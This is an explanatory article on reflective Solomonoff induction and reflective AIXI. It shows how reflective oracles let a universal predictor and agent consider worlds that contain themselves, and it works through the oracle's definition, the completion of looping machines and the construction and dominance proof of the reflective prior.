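# Reflective Solomonoff Induction and Reflective AIXI

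## Why a universal predictor cannot contain itself, and what a reflective oracle changes

Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI are idealised reasoners from the mathematical theory of prediction and decision, based on two older constructions. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff set out in the 1960s, predicts a stream of data by weighing every computer program that could have produced it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter later built on it, is an agent that uses the same kind of prediction to choose its actions. Many theorists treat Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the closest thing available to a definition of perfect prediction and perfect action for a reasoner with unlimited time to compute.

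Solomonoff induction and AIXI consider only worlds that are computer programs, and no computer program can carry out either of them exactly. So neither considers a world that contains itself or another reasoner of equal power. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), presented at the AGI 2015 conference, describes versions of both that do. The worlds they consider may consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the same device. Such an oracle is also enough to compute the new predictor and agent, so the worlds they consider include ones that contain them.

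### Solomonoff induction and AIXI in outline

Solomonoff induction takes the bits seen so far and returns a probability for the next bit. Its hypotheses are programs that print endless strings of bits. Each program gets a prior weight of 2^-n, where n is its length in bits. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with the data. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1.

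Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them: a 12-bit program that alternates forever, and a 22-bit program that alternates for ten bits and then prints only ones. The short program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the long one, so the predictor assigns probability 1,024/1,025 to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1, the short program is ruled out and the long one gets all the weight. In reality infinitely many programs fit the data at every stage, but the arithmetic is the same.

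Hypotheses may also be probabilistic. A hypothesis ν then assigns a probability ν(x) to every string x, and updating multiplies its weight by the probability that it gave to what happened. The predictor is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν, and its forecast for a 1 after the string x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Since the sum contains the term w(ν) · ν(x), the value ξ(x) can never fall below that term. Theorists call this property *dominance*. It means, as Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains, that the evidence can favour a hypothesis in the class over the predictor only up to a fixed bound. The bound here is the factor 1/w(ν). But the argument works only for hypotheses that appear in the sum. About a world that is not on the list it promises nothing.

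AIXI adds actions to Solomonoff induction. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The record of past actions and percepts is its *history*. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the history and the latest action and return the next percept, possibly at random. Shorter programs again get more weight, and AIXI updates the weights after each percept. It then computes the expected total reward for each available action under the weighted mixture, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest total. It discounts distant rewards to keep the total finite.

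### Where the obstacle lies

To forecast exactly, the predictor needs the next bit of every program on its list. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, so a predictor that ran its hypotheses one after another would hang on the first of these. Fallenstein and colleagues say in their talk that the predictor must not loop even if a hypothesis loops.

No program can decide in general whether another program halts, so we cannot exclude the looping programs in advance, and the standard construction keeps them. Its hypotheses are then *semimeasures*, probability assignments in which the chances of a 0 and a 1 may add up to less than 1, because some of the probability belongs to programs that have stopped producing output. If we run all the programs side by side for longer and longer, the estimate of ξ(x) rises towards its true value. The forecast is a ratio of two such estimates,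 so it can move both up and down. It converges, but no one can tell when it is close. Such a quantity is called *limit computable*. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, although a version that falls short of the best expected reward by at most some small ε is.

With a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts, the predictor can compute its forecasts to any accuracy. But the predictor is then a machine with a halting oracle, while its hypotheses are still machines without one, so a world that contains the predictor is not among its hypotheses. *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), a summary that Jessica Taylor posted under her forum name, states that an environment containing a Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, so Solomonoff induction has no guarantee of accuracy there.

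We could let the hypotheses use the halting oracle as well. The predictor must then handle looping among machines that have a halting oracle, but a halting oracle decides halting only for machines without one. A stronger oracle would settle those cases but raise the same difficulty one level up. Kusum generalizes this to any deterministic oracle A. Let the hypotheses be the semimeasures that machines with A can approximate from below. Machines with A can approximate the forecasts of a dominant predictor for this class only in the limit. The next oracle up, which solves the halting problem for machines with A (logicians call it the Turing jump of A), makes those forecasts computable. But letting the hypotheses use this oracle too enlarges the class, and machines with the new oracle cannot compute the forecasts of a dominant predictor for the larger class.

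Perhaps the predictor needs only some bit to use when a hypothesis loops, and does not need to find out whether it loops. Fallenstein and colleagues considered an oracle that returns a machine's output if that output is 0 or 1, and may return either bit if the machine loops. The machines may themselves query this oracle. No such oracle can exist, because a program can ask the oracle for its own output and then output the opposite bit. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain a complete description of itself, a trick programmers call quining.) If the oracle returns 0, the program outputs 1, and if the oracle returns 1, the program outputs 0, so the oracle is wrong either way. The freedom to return either bit for looping machines does not help, because this program always halts after flipping the bit it receives. Any oracle that answers such questions deterministically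 fails in the same way.

### Where the idea came from

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), a forum post published on 15 November, a year before the conference talk, argued that the problem comes from the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent and is not specific to AIXI. Such an agent may be unsure which world it is in, but it must be able to work out everything that happens in each candidate world. If the agent lives in one of those worlds, it must work out its own choices and those of anyone who predicts it. The usual way to avoid the resulting contradiction is to consider only worlds with no oracles or with oracles strictly weaker than the agent's. AIXI does this, so it cannot consider worlds that contain itself.

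Game theory handles a similar problem differently, by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both choices are definite and both players can foresee them, one player always has a reason to switch. When both flip fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy. Fallenstein proposed letting the oracle randomise too.

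The post did this with heavy set-theoretic machinery. In a comment, Paul Christiano described a version for computer scientists that used probabilistic Turing machines instead of logical sentences. He wrote that he and Scott Aaronson had discussed it in March 2013, and that he and Taylor had worked on it that April after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fallenstein adopted the suggestion and simplified it on the forum over the following months. The early version gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability one no matter how the oracle behaves. Fallenstein's post *Multibit reflective oracles* removed that restriction, and a later post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, showed that questions about one bit of output at a time suffice.

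Two papers followed, and MIRI announced both in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* in April 2015. One covers Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and the conference talk was based on it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines the oracle and applies it to game theory.

### The definition

A *probabilistic oracle machine* is a program that can also flip a fair coin and send questions to an oracle O, which answers each with a single bit. On an input string x, the machine outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. T(1 | x) and T(0 | x) denote the probabilities that machine T, running with O, outputs 1 and 0 on input x. The probability that T runs forever is 1 − T(1 | x) − T(0 | x).

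A question to the oracle is a triple (T, x, p) of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Informally, the question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle may answer at random, and O(T, x, p) is the probability that it returns 1. Each call is an independent draw, even when the question is repeated.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every question (T, x, p):

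1. If T(1 | x) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
2. If T(0 | x) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

T runs with O, so T's probabilities depend on O's answers, and these conditions require O's answers to fit T's probabilities. An oracle that satisfies the conditions is a *fixed point*, a set of answers consistent with the behaviour they cause.

Suppose that on input x, T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and loops with probability 0.2. The first condition requires the answer 1 for any p below 0.3, and the second requires the answer 0 for any p above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5 neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0 or 1, at random or otherwise. The width of this range is the probability that T loops. If T always halts, the range shrinks to the single point p = T(1 | x).

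The second condition cannot be strengthened to "if T(1 | x) < p, then the oracle returns 0". The two versions are equivalent for machines that always halt, but no oracle, even a randomised one, can satisfy the stronger version for all machines. Let R be a machine that queries the oracle on (R, empty input, 1/2) until it receives a 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle returns 0 with any positive probability, R eventually receives a 0 and outputs 1 with certainty, so the first condition requires the oracle to return 1 every time. But if the oracle returns 1 every time, R runs forever and outputs 1 with probability zero, so the stronger version requires a 0. The actual second condition avoids this contradiction because R also outputs 0 with probability zero, so the oracle may keep returning 1. A reflective oracle therefore depends on being allowed to randomise at the borderline and to give inaccurate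 answers about machines that loop.

Later work restricts the oracle's answers in the free zone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses *step* reflective oracles, and Kusum does the same. In the example above, the 2016 definition does not constrain how the answers at p = 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45 relate to each other. A step oracle must have a single number q from 0.3 to 0.5 such that it returns 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and it may randomise only at q. This stricter form extends more easily to machines that output more than two symbols. It also makes q a natural stand-in for the probability that T "would have" output 1, which makes looping machines usable as hypotheses.

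### The machine that does the opposite

The program that produced a contradiction with the deterministic oracle can now run with a reflective one. Let T be the machine that outputs 1 − O(T, empty input, 1/2). It queries the oracle on whether T is more likely than not to output 1, then flips the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then T outputs 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q.

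If q is greater than 1/2, then T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2, so the second condition requires the oracle to return 0 with certainty. That makes q equal to 0, a contradiction. If q is less than 1/2, then T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so the first condition requires q to be 1, again a contradiction. The remaining value, q = 1/2, is consistent because T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer by flipping a fair coin. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must therefore return 1 on this query with probability 1/2.

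*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that the machine's probability of outputting 1 must equal the threshold in the query. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds. If the machine asks about 0.7 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the only consistent oracle returns 1 with probability 0.3, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Allowing random answers replaces the contradiction that definite answers produce with an equation for probabilities, which has a solution.

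The oracle's coin flips must be independent across calls. If a second machine tries to predict T's output by sending the oracle the same question T sends, it gets its own coin flip, which agrees with T's half the time. A machine can learn another machine's probabilities from the oracle, but not the outcomes of that machine's coin flips. If both calls shared one flip, the second machine could predict T perfectly, and the contradiction would return as soon as T predicted the second machine in the same way.

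### Existence, computability and choice

A reflective oracle must give consistent answers for all machines at once, including machines that query it about each other, so a consistent answer for one machine does not show that such an oracle exists. The 2015 game-theory paper proves that reflective oracles exist. Its proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the one in Fallenstein's first post, but it gives no way to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues note that it also relies on the axiom of choice.

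They then showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. For each of this oracle's answers, an ordinary program can print a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. Roughly, the program searches through finite tables of approximate answers to the first k questions, checks each table against the two conditions for k steps of running time, and backtracks when a table has no consistent extension. Wyeth and colleagues call the result surprising, because the original construction had looked as if it might fall outside the arithmetical hierarchy, logicians' standard ranking of uncomputable problems. As with any limit computable object, one can stop the program at any time and read off a guess, but nobody can say how far off it is. No one can build an exact reflective oracle, and the 2015 talk acknowledges that none exists in the real world.

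Although these oracles reveal a lot about programs, Leike and colleagues proved that no single machine can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. Their argument uses the "do the opposite" trick again. Suppose some machine could decide halting this way, and run it with the limit-computable oracle. A program that can decide halting can compute that oracle's answers to good accuracy without querying it for them. So it could compute the oracle's answer about itself, output the opposite bit with certainty, and contradict the first or the second condition.

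The result excludes a method that works with every reflective oracle, and the argument also excludes any method for a particular limit-computable oracle. The result does not exclude a specially chosen oracle whose free answers about looping machines happen to encode which programs loop, because the two conditions allow such an oracle.

A reflective oracle supplies an answer for every machine, including those that would never produce one themselves. The predictor therefore doesn't have to separate looping hypotheses from the others, and it doesn't need a halting oracle. No oracle could separate them for machines that can query it. As *Multibit reflective oracles* explains, a machine could ask the oracle whether it goes into an infinite loop, and loop if and only if the answer is no.

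These free answers also mean that there are many reflective oracles. These oracles can differ on looping machines and on self-referential ones. One self-referential machine outputs O(itself, empty input, 1/2), copying the oracle's bit where T flipped it. If the oracle returns 1 with certainty, the machine outputs 1, so the answer is correct. The definition equally allows the oracle to return 0 with certainty or to return each bit with probability 1/2. The choice of oracle matters in games. Fallenstein and colleagues showed in the game-theory paper that each Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) has a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it. The constructions therefore begin by choosing one reflective oracle O, which the predictor, its hypotheses and every other reasoner inside those hypotheses all consult.

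## How to build the reflective universal prior

Given a reflective oracle O, we can build a predictor that does for oracle machines what Solomonoff induction does for ordinary programs. It takes the bits seen so far, weighs every probabilistic oracle machine that could have produced them, and samples the next bit with the appropriate probability. The predictor must be an oracle machine that uses O, or it would again be outside its own list of hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues gave a few lines of pseudocode for such a predictor in their 2015 talk. In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave a variant that allows a wider choice of prior weights.

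### Hypotheses as next-bit machines

In ordinary Solomonoff induction a hypothesis is a program that prints an endless string. Fallenstein and colleagues use a different format. Their hypothesis is a machine T that takes the string x seen so far as input and returns one bit, its possibly random continuation of x. A machine for the sequence 010101... returns the opposite of the last bit of x. A machine for a biased coin ignores x altogether. The probability that T gives to a whole string of n bits is the product of its next-bit probabilities:

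T(x) = T(x₁ | empty string) · T(x₂ | x₁) · ... · T(xₙ | x₁...xₙ₋₁).

This format suits the oracle, since the question (T, x, p) is already about the probability of a 1 after x.

A next-bit machine has no memory apart from x. Suppose a program flips one coin and then prints only zeros or only ones. The corresponding next-bit machine flips a coin on the empty input and copies the last bit on every other input. More generally, a next-bit machine can imitate a printing program by rerunning it from the start with fresh coin flips until its output begins with x, then returning the bit that comes next.

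The imitation is exact if the program never stops printing. If the program may stop, one of the reruns can hang. The next-bit format loses some hypotheses that may stop printing. As Leike and colleagues note, a program can approximate certain semimeasures from below, but no program can approximate their next-bit probabilities from below. The format still keeps every computable probability measure, so it loses no hypotheses that never stop printing.

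### A sampler that halts even when the machine loops

The predictor cannot simply run its hypotheses, because some of them loop. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore replace each machine T with a machine N that only sends questions about T to the oracle. On input x, N works as follows:

1. Set the threshold p to 1/2.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, query the oracle on (T, x, p), return its answer and stop.
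3. On tails, query the oracle on (T, x, p) and move the threshold. If the answer is 1, move up; if it is 0, move down. The first move goes to 3/4 or 1/4, and each later move is half as long as the one before. Then go back to step 2.

Each round ends the procedure with probability 1/2, so N is still running after n rounds with probability 2^-n, and it needs two rounds on average. N runs forever only if the coin lands tails every time, which has probability zero. N therefore halts with probability one for any T and any oracle, even one that is not reflective.

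Suppose T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle must then return 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above it, and the search proceeds like this:

| Round | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Chance that N stops in this round | Probability of having returned 1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
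| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 1 | 1/32 | 0.28125 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | 1 | 1/64 | 0.296875 |

The answers 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 are the first binary digits of 0.3, which is 0.010011001... in binary. N stops in round k with probability 2^-k, which is also the place value of the k-th binary digit. So the chance that N returns 1 is 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ..., which is exactly 0.3.

The oracle may answer at random when the threshold equals the true probability, but N still returns 1 with the correct probability. For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle returns 1 with probability q at the threshold 1/2. On heads, N returns 1 with probability q. On tails, if the oracle answered 1, the search moves up to 3/4 and every later answer is 0. If it answered 0, the search moves down to 1/4 and every later answer is 1. So after tails, N returns 1 with probability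 1 − q. The average of q and 1 − q is 1/2 for any q.

We can now show that N never lowers the probability of either bit, even if T sometimes loops. Let a = T(1 | x) and b = 1 − T(0 | x), so b − a is the probability that T loops. Each round uses exactly one oracle answer, however the coin lands, so we may assume that N queries first and flips afterwards. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, ... be the answers that an endless search would receive. N returns Aₖ with probability 2^-k, so given these answers it returns 1 with probability p\* = A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + ..., the number whose binary digits are the answers. The search thresholds also converge to p\*. Since the answers may be random, p\* may be random too, and N's overall probability of returning 1 is the expected value of p\*.

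The value p\* always lies between a and b. The search keeps an interval around p\* whose upper end starts at 1 and drops only to thresholds at which the oracle returned 0. If p\* were below a, the upper end would eventually fall below a, so the oracle would have returned 0 at a threshold below a, which the definition of a reflective oracle forbids. Similarly, if p\* were above b, the oracle would have returned 1 at a threshold above b, which the definition also forbids. The expected value of p\* therefore lies between a and b, so N returns 1 with probability at least T(1 | x) and 0 with probability at least T(0 | x).

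### Completion and the reflective environment class

Leike and colleagues call this replacement of T *completion*. The completed hypothesis, written T̄, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to the expected value of p\* and gives 0 the remaining probability. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so T̄ is a probability measure, while T may be only a semimeasure. If T always halts, completion changes nothing. For the machine from the previous section that loops with probability 0.2, the completed probability of a 1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle determines the exact value.

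The expected value is necessary because the 2016 definition allows the oracle to answer erratically about looping machines. Take a machine that always loops and an oracle that answers every question about it with a fair coin flip. Then p\* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the completed probability is 1/2. With a step oracle, whose answers about T on x switch from 1 to 0 at a single number q, the search always converges to q, so no expected value is needed. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that an oracle machine can compute the completed probability to any precision, because each query halves the range of possible values. The same computation works with the looser 2016 oracle if the search is run on the machine N instead of T. N halts with probability one, so the oracle's answers about it must be accurate, and the search converges to the completed probability.

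Completion depends on T's code, not only on its output probabilities. For example, two different programs that both loop forever define the same semimeasure, but the oracle may complete one to fair coin flips and the other to a string of zeros.

Leike and colleagues remark that a machine that runs other machines gets a completion consistent with theirs. The 2016 definition guarantees this if the outer machine uses the sampler N for the inner one, because the sampler makes the same oracle queries about the same code. If the outer machine instead executes the inner one step by step and loops when it loops, the definition's two conditions allow the oracle to complete them differently. The oracle in *Multibit reflective oracles* satisfies extra equations that rule this out by requiring a machine's completed probabilities to stay the same after one ordinary step of computation.

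The *reflective environment class* consists of the completions T̄₁, T̄₂, T̄₃, ... of all probabilistic oracle machines, run with the same oracle O. For an agent, each machine reads the history and the latest action and outputs the next percept in a binary code, one bit at a time. It takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts.

A mixture has to run through its hypotheses one after another, so it needs a list of them. An ordinary program can list this class by listing the code of every machine. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this works because completion leaves no looping machines to filter out. They also show that the class contains all computable measures, whichever reflective oracle we choose.

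### The earlier version, which tested its hypotheses

Fallenstein's first forum version of the prior had no completion. Its oracle returned "false" on every question about a machine that had a positive chance of looping under some possible oracle, so the prior had to filter out invalid hypotheses first. A hypothesis was a machine meant to print an endless string, and it was valid if it did so with probability one under every oracle.

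A single oracle query about a helper machine tests whether H is valid. The helper picks a random whole number n, from a distribution in which arbitrarily large numbers have positive probability, and runs H until H has printed n bits. It returns 1 if H prints them all and loops otherwise. If H is valid, the helper always returns 1, and the oracle confirms that its probability of returning 1 is above zero. If H can stall at some point, the helper has a positive chance of picking a number beyond that point and looping, and the oracle returns "false".

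The machine that samples from the prior must halt under every oracle, since otherwise the oracle would give no useful answers about the prior. It therefore can't keep drawing random programs until one passes the test, because under a bad oracle that always returns "false", no program would pass and the machine would search forever. Fallenstein's machine instead drew only one program. If the program failed the test, the machine printed an endless string of zeros. If it passed, the machine printed a 1 followed by the program's output, which it produced with the same coin-flip search as above. Recovering the intended prior then required conditioning on the first bit being 1.

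The marker bit is mathematically harmless, but every later calculation has to include it. *Multibit reflective oracles* removes both the test and the marker. It draws any program M′ with probability proportional to 2^-length, runs it, and uses the oracle to fill in the probabilities if the program stalls. The proof of dominance takes one line. The combined machine picks M′ with probability w, so it prints x with probability at least w times that of M′, and the oracle never lowers a probability when it fills in the gaps. This construction requires a more complicated oracle, which must answer questions about output strings of any length. The 2015 talk and the 2016 paper keep the one-bit oracle, which requires extra work when conditioning on the past.

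### Weighting the machines

Each machine T needs a prior weight w(T), and simpler machines should get more weight. One option is w(T) = 2^-length(T), where length(T) is the number of bits in T's code. These weights are computable, and with a suitable programming language they add up to exactly 1. One can then draw a machine T with probability w(T) by flipping a coin for each bit of the code until the code is complete.

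Leike and colleagues mention the weight 2^-K(T), which they call the Solomonoff prior. K(T) is the length of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine output a description of T. It can be much smaller than the length of T. For example, code that repeats one block a million times is long but has a small K. No program can compute K, because we can keep searching for shorter descriptions of T but can't be certain that we have found the shortest. We can therefore only approximate the weights 2^-K(T) from below, which makes them *lower semicomputable*. They also add up to less than 1, and no program can compute the shortfall to arbitrary precision.

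The mixture has the same form as before, with completed oracle machines in place of ordinary programs:

ξ(x) = Σ w(T) · T̄(x).

A predictor should return 1 after the string x with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x). The method for finding an oracle machine that does this depends on the weights.

### Conditioning by rejection sampling

Fallenstein and colleagues use rejection sampling, a standard method that samples from a conditional distribution by discarding draws that do not meet the condition. On input x, their predictor draws a machine T with probability w(T) and forms its safe version N. It accepts N with the probability that N assigns to x, and otherwise starts over. Once it accepts an N, it runs N on x and returns the result. The predictor can do the acceptance step by having N generate each bit of x in turn, given the true earlier bits, and accepting N if every generated bit matches x.

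Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with weight 3/4 and a biased coin with weight 1/4 that lands 1 with probability 0.3. The data are 00. The fair coin gives the data probability 0.25 and the biased coin gives them 0.49. In one attempt the predictor accepts the fair coin with probability 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.1875 and the biased coin with probability 0.25 · 0.49 = 0.1225. So it accepts something in 31% of attempts and needs a little over three attempts on average. The fair coin makes up about 60% of the accepted draws, and the predictor returns 1 with probability about 0.42, the same figures that Bayes' rule gives.

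The procedure halts with probability one if the weights add up to 1. Each attempt succeeds with probability ξ(x), which is above zero because the list includes the fair coin, and the fair coin gives every string some probability. But after 100 flips of a real fair coin, ξ(x) is typically not far above 2^-100, so the predictor needs an enormous number of attempts. This does not matter for an idealised reasoner with unlimited time.

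The predictor is now a machine that takes a string, uses the oracle and returns a bit, so it is one of the hypotheses. Its probability for a whole string x is the product of the ratios ξ(x₁)/ξ(empty string), ξ(x₁x₂)/ξ(x₁) and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving ξ(x), because ξ(empty string) is 1. The predictor therefore reproduces the mixture exactly and dominates every member of the class for the same reason as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

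Wyeth and colleagues note that this proof does not extend to weights that are only approximable from below. Suppose the weights add up to 0.9, so the procedure that draws a machine hangs with probability 0.1 in each attempt. This matters little at first, but the probability that an attempt succeeds is ξ(x), which shrinks as the data grow, while the probability of hanging stays the same. When ξ(x) has fallen to 0.001, the predictor hangs in about 99% of cases. The oracle would then determine nearly all of the forecast, and could do so arbitrarily.

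### Conditioning with the posterior

Another idea is to compute ξ(x1)/ξ(x) directly. With such weights, an oracle machine can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but the estimated ratio can move both up and down, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that it is unknown whether an oracle machine can sample from these ratios, and without such a machine there is nothing for the oracle to complete.

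The 2016 construction avoids this by dividing by a different number. It defines a machine S whose probability of returning the bit a after x is

S(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(a | x), with w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ̄(x).

Here ν ranges over the reflective environment class, and ξ̄ is the completion of S. The posterior weight w(ν | x) follows Bayes' rule, except that the denominator is the probability that the *completed* predictor assigned to the data.

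ξ̄ appears in the definition of S, and S appears in the definition of ξ̄. The posterior is still well defined, because ξ̄(x) depends only on forecasts for strings shorter than x. For the empty string ξ̄ is 1, so the posterior weights equal the prior weights, and this fixes S's probabilities for the first bit. The oracle completes them, which fixes ξ̄ for strings of length one. These values fix the posterior after one bit, and so on. Leike and colleagues make this point in a single sentence. In Wyeth and colleagues, who write out the machine for a mixture over players' strategies, the machine also contains its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem. It uses this code only to query the oracle about itself on shorter strings. It never runs a copy of itself, so it does not start an endless chain of simulations.

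S can now sample its next bit. The oracle lets it estimate ν(x), ν(a | x) and ξ̄(x) to any precision, and it can approximate each weight w(ν) from below, so it can approximate the whole sum from below. To sample the bit, S draws a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while marking off intervals between 0 and 1 for each output. Whenever its estimate of a bit's probability rises, S marks off a new interval for that bit, as long as the increase. Once the digits drawn so far guarantee that the random number lies in a marked interval, S returns the corresponding bit. If the number lies in the part that S never marks, S runs forever, and the oracle's completion covers this case.

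Suppose the fair coin has weight 0.6 and the biased coin, which gives 1 with probability 0.3, has weight 0.2. The other 0.2 is missing. At the start, S returns 1 with probability 0.36, returns 0 with probability 0.44 and hangs with probability 0.2. The oracle may complete the probability of a 1 to anything from 0.36 to 0.56. If the completed value is 0.4, then ξ̄(0) = 0.6. After a first bit of 0, the posterior weight of the fair coin is 0.6 · 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.5, and that of the biased coin is 0.2 · 0.7 / 0.6, about 0.23. The missing weight grows from 0.2 to about 0.27. Under rejection sampling, the chance of hanging would instead rise to 0.2 / 0.64, about 0.31.

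The missing weight behaves like one more hypothesis whose predictions the oracle supplies. In the example, the oracle gave 0.16 of the missing 0.2 to the bit 0 and 0.04 to the bit 1, so this extra hypothesis predicted 0 with probability 0.8. Since the first bit was 0, its weight went up, as Bayes' rule requires. In general, the difference between ξ̄(x) and Σ w(ν) · ν(x) is never negative, as the proof below shows, and the differences for x0 and x1 add up to the difference for x. So ξ̄ equals the weighted sum over the whole class plus one further probability measure multiplied by the missing weight. If the prior weights add up to 1, the extra part vanishes and ξ̄ is the Bayesian mixture.

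### The mixture belongs to its own class and dominates it

S is an oracle machine, so it appears on the list T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., and its completion ξ̄ belongs to the reflective environment class. Leike and colleagues call this proposition "Bayes is in the Class". Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no counterpart to this result.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, gives the proof of dominance in full. For a string x and a next bit a, it runs:

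ξ̄(xa) = ξ̄(x) · ξ̄(a | x)

≥ ξ̄(x) · S(a | x)

= ξ̄(x) · Σ w(ν) · (ν(x) / ξ̄(x)) · ν(a | x)

= Σ w(ν) · ν(xa)

≥ w(ν) · ν(xa) for every ν in the class.

The first line splits the probability of a string into the probability of its beginning and the probability of its last bit. Only the second line uses the reflective property of the oracle. Completion never lowers the probability of a bit, so ξ̄(a | x) is at least S(a | x). The third line substitutes the definition of S, and the factor ξ̄(x) cancels. The last line keeps only one term of the sum.

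The construction divides by ξ̄(x) to get this cancellation. With any other denominator, a ratio would remain, and it could shrink with each bit until the bound was worthless. The definition of S also assumes that the posterior weights after x add up to at most 1, since otherwise S's probabilities for the next bit would make no sense. The proof justifies this assumption, because the sum of the weights is Σ w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ̄(x), which is at most 1 by the fourth line applied to x.

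The dominance constant is again the prior weight, and convergence of the forecasts follows from this bound.

Since ξ̄ is in the class, the sum that defines S has a term for ξ̄ itself. This term involves the current string x, not only shorter ones, so the definition is self-referential. The oracle resolves this because S needs only the oracle's answers about S on x, and a reflective oracle must give answers that fit S's resulting behaviour. If the prior weights add up to 1, the predictor's forecast f equals g, the average forecast of all the other hypotheses under their posterior weights. This is because f = (1 − w) · g + w · f, where w is the weight of ξ̄, and the only solution is f = g.

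The predictor's confidence that a copy of itself is producing the data also never changes, because the copy always makes the same forecasts as the predictor. After any data x, the posterior weight of ξ̄ is w · ξ̄(x) / ξ̄(x), which equals its prior weight w.

### More than two symbols

A percept usually carries more than one bit of information. The 2016 paper encodes each percept as a binary string and completes it bit by bit. This works, but Wyeth and colleagues note that the algorithms then have to operate on single bits of a code. They instead let the oracle handle any finite set of symbols. Each question now also includes a symbol α, and the oracle reports whether the machine outputs α with probability above p.

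The loose definition of 2016 does not carry over to alphabets with more than two symbols. Consider a machine that always loops and whose possible outputs are a, b and c. If we applied the loose conditions to each symbol separately, the oracle could return 1 to every question about this machine. The search for each symbol's probability would then converge to 1, and the three results would add up to 3. With two symbols, the problem does not arise because one search fixes the probability of a 1 and the probability of a 0 is the remainder. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require a number for each symbol. The numbers must add up to 1, and none may be lower than the machine's actual probability of returning that symbol. The oracle must answer 1 to questions about probabilities below a symbol's number and 0 to questions about probabilities above it. They prove that such oracles exist and that some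 of them are limit computable.

A machine that acts as an environment should output percepts, and the oracle should spread any missing probability over percepts only. This can be done with a single *typed* oracle, whose probabilities sum to 1 over the actions and, separately, over the percepts. If a machine outputs a symbol of the wrong type, the oracle treats this as if the machine had looped. Separate oracles for actions and percepts would not work, because each would have to answer queries about machines that query the other. A typed oracle also makes it possible to put a prior on the agent's own actions.

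### What depends on the universal machine and on the oracle

The prior rests on two arbitrary choices. One is the universal machine, which determines K(T) and so the weights. Switching to another machine changes K(T) by at most a constant number of bits c, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. Every weight and every dominance constant therefore changes by a factor of at most 2^c. The constant c does not depend on the data or on T, but it can be large, since someone can design a universal machine that gives an absurd hypothesis a one-bit description. A predictor recovers from this once it has enough data. The consequences can be far worse for an agent, as Leike shows for AIXI, because the agent's beliefs also determine which data it sees.

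The reflective prior depends on a choice of oracle, which ordinary Solomonoff induction does not have. A machine that always halts and never queries the oracle has the same completion under every reflective oracle, so its forecasts and its dominance constant don't depend on the choice. Looping machines, however, can have different completions under different oracles. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability measure, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle puts it in the class. They take a machine that loops forever without querying the oracle, assign it the desired measure as its completion, and prove that a full reflective oracle with this assignment exists. No single oracle can include all measures, because there are only countably many machines and uncountably many measures.

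A program that loops forever can be very short, so it would also have a high weight. Suppose the shortest looping program has 10 bits and the weights are 2^-length. Then some reflective oracle completes it to an arbitrary uncomputable sequence, and under that oracle the predictor gives every finite prefix of this sequence a probability of at least 1/1,024. Simplicity therefore depends on the oracle as well as on the programming language. The damage is again limited, because a computable hypothesis of weight w still has dominance constant w.

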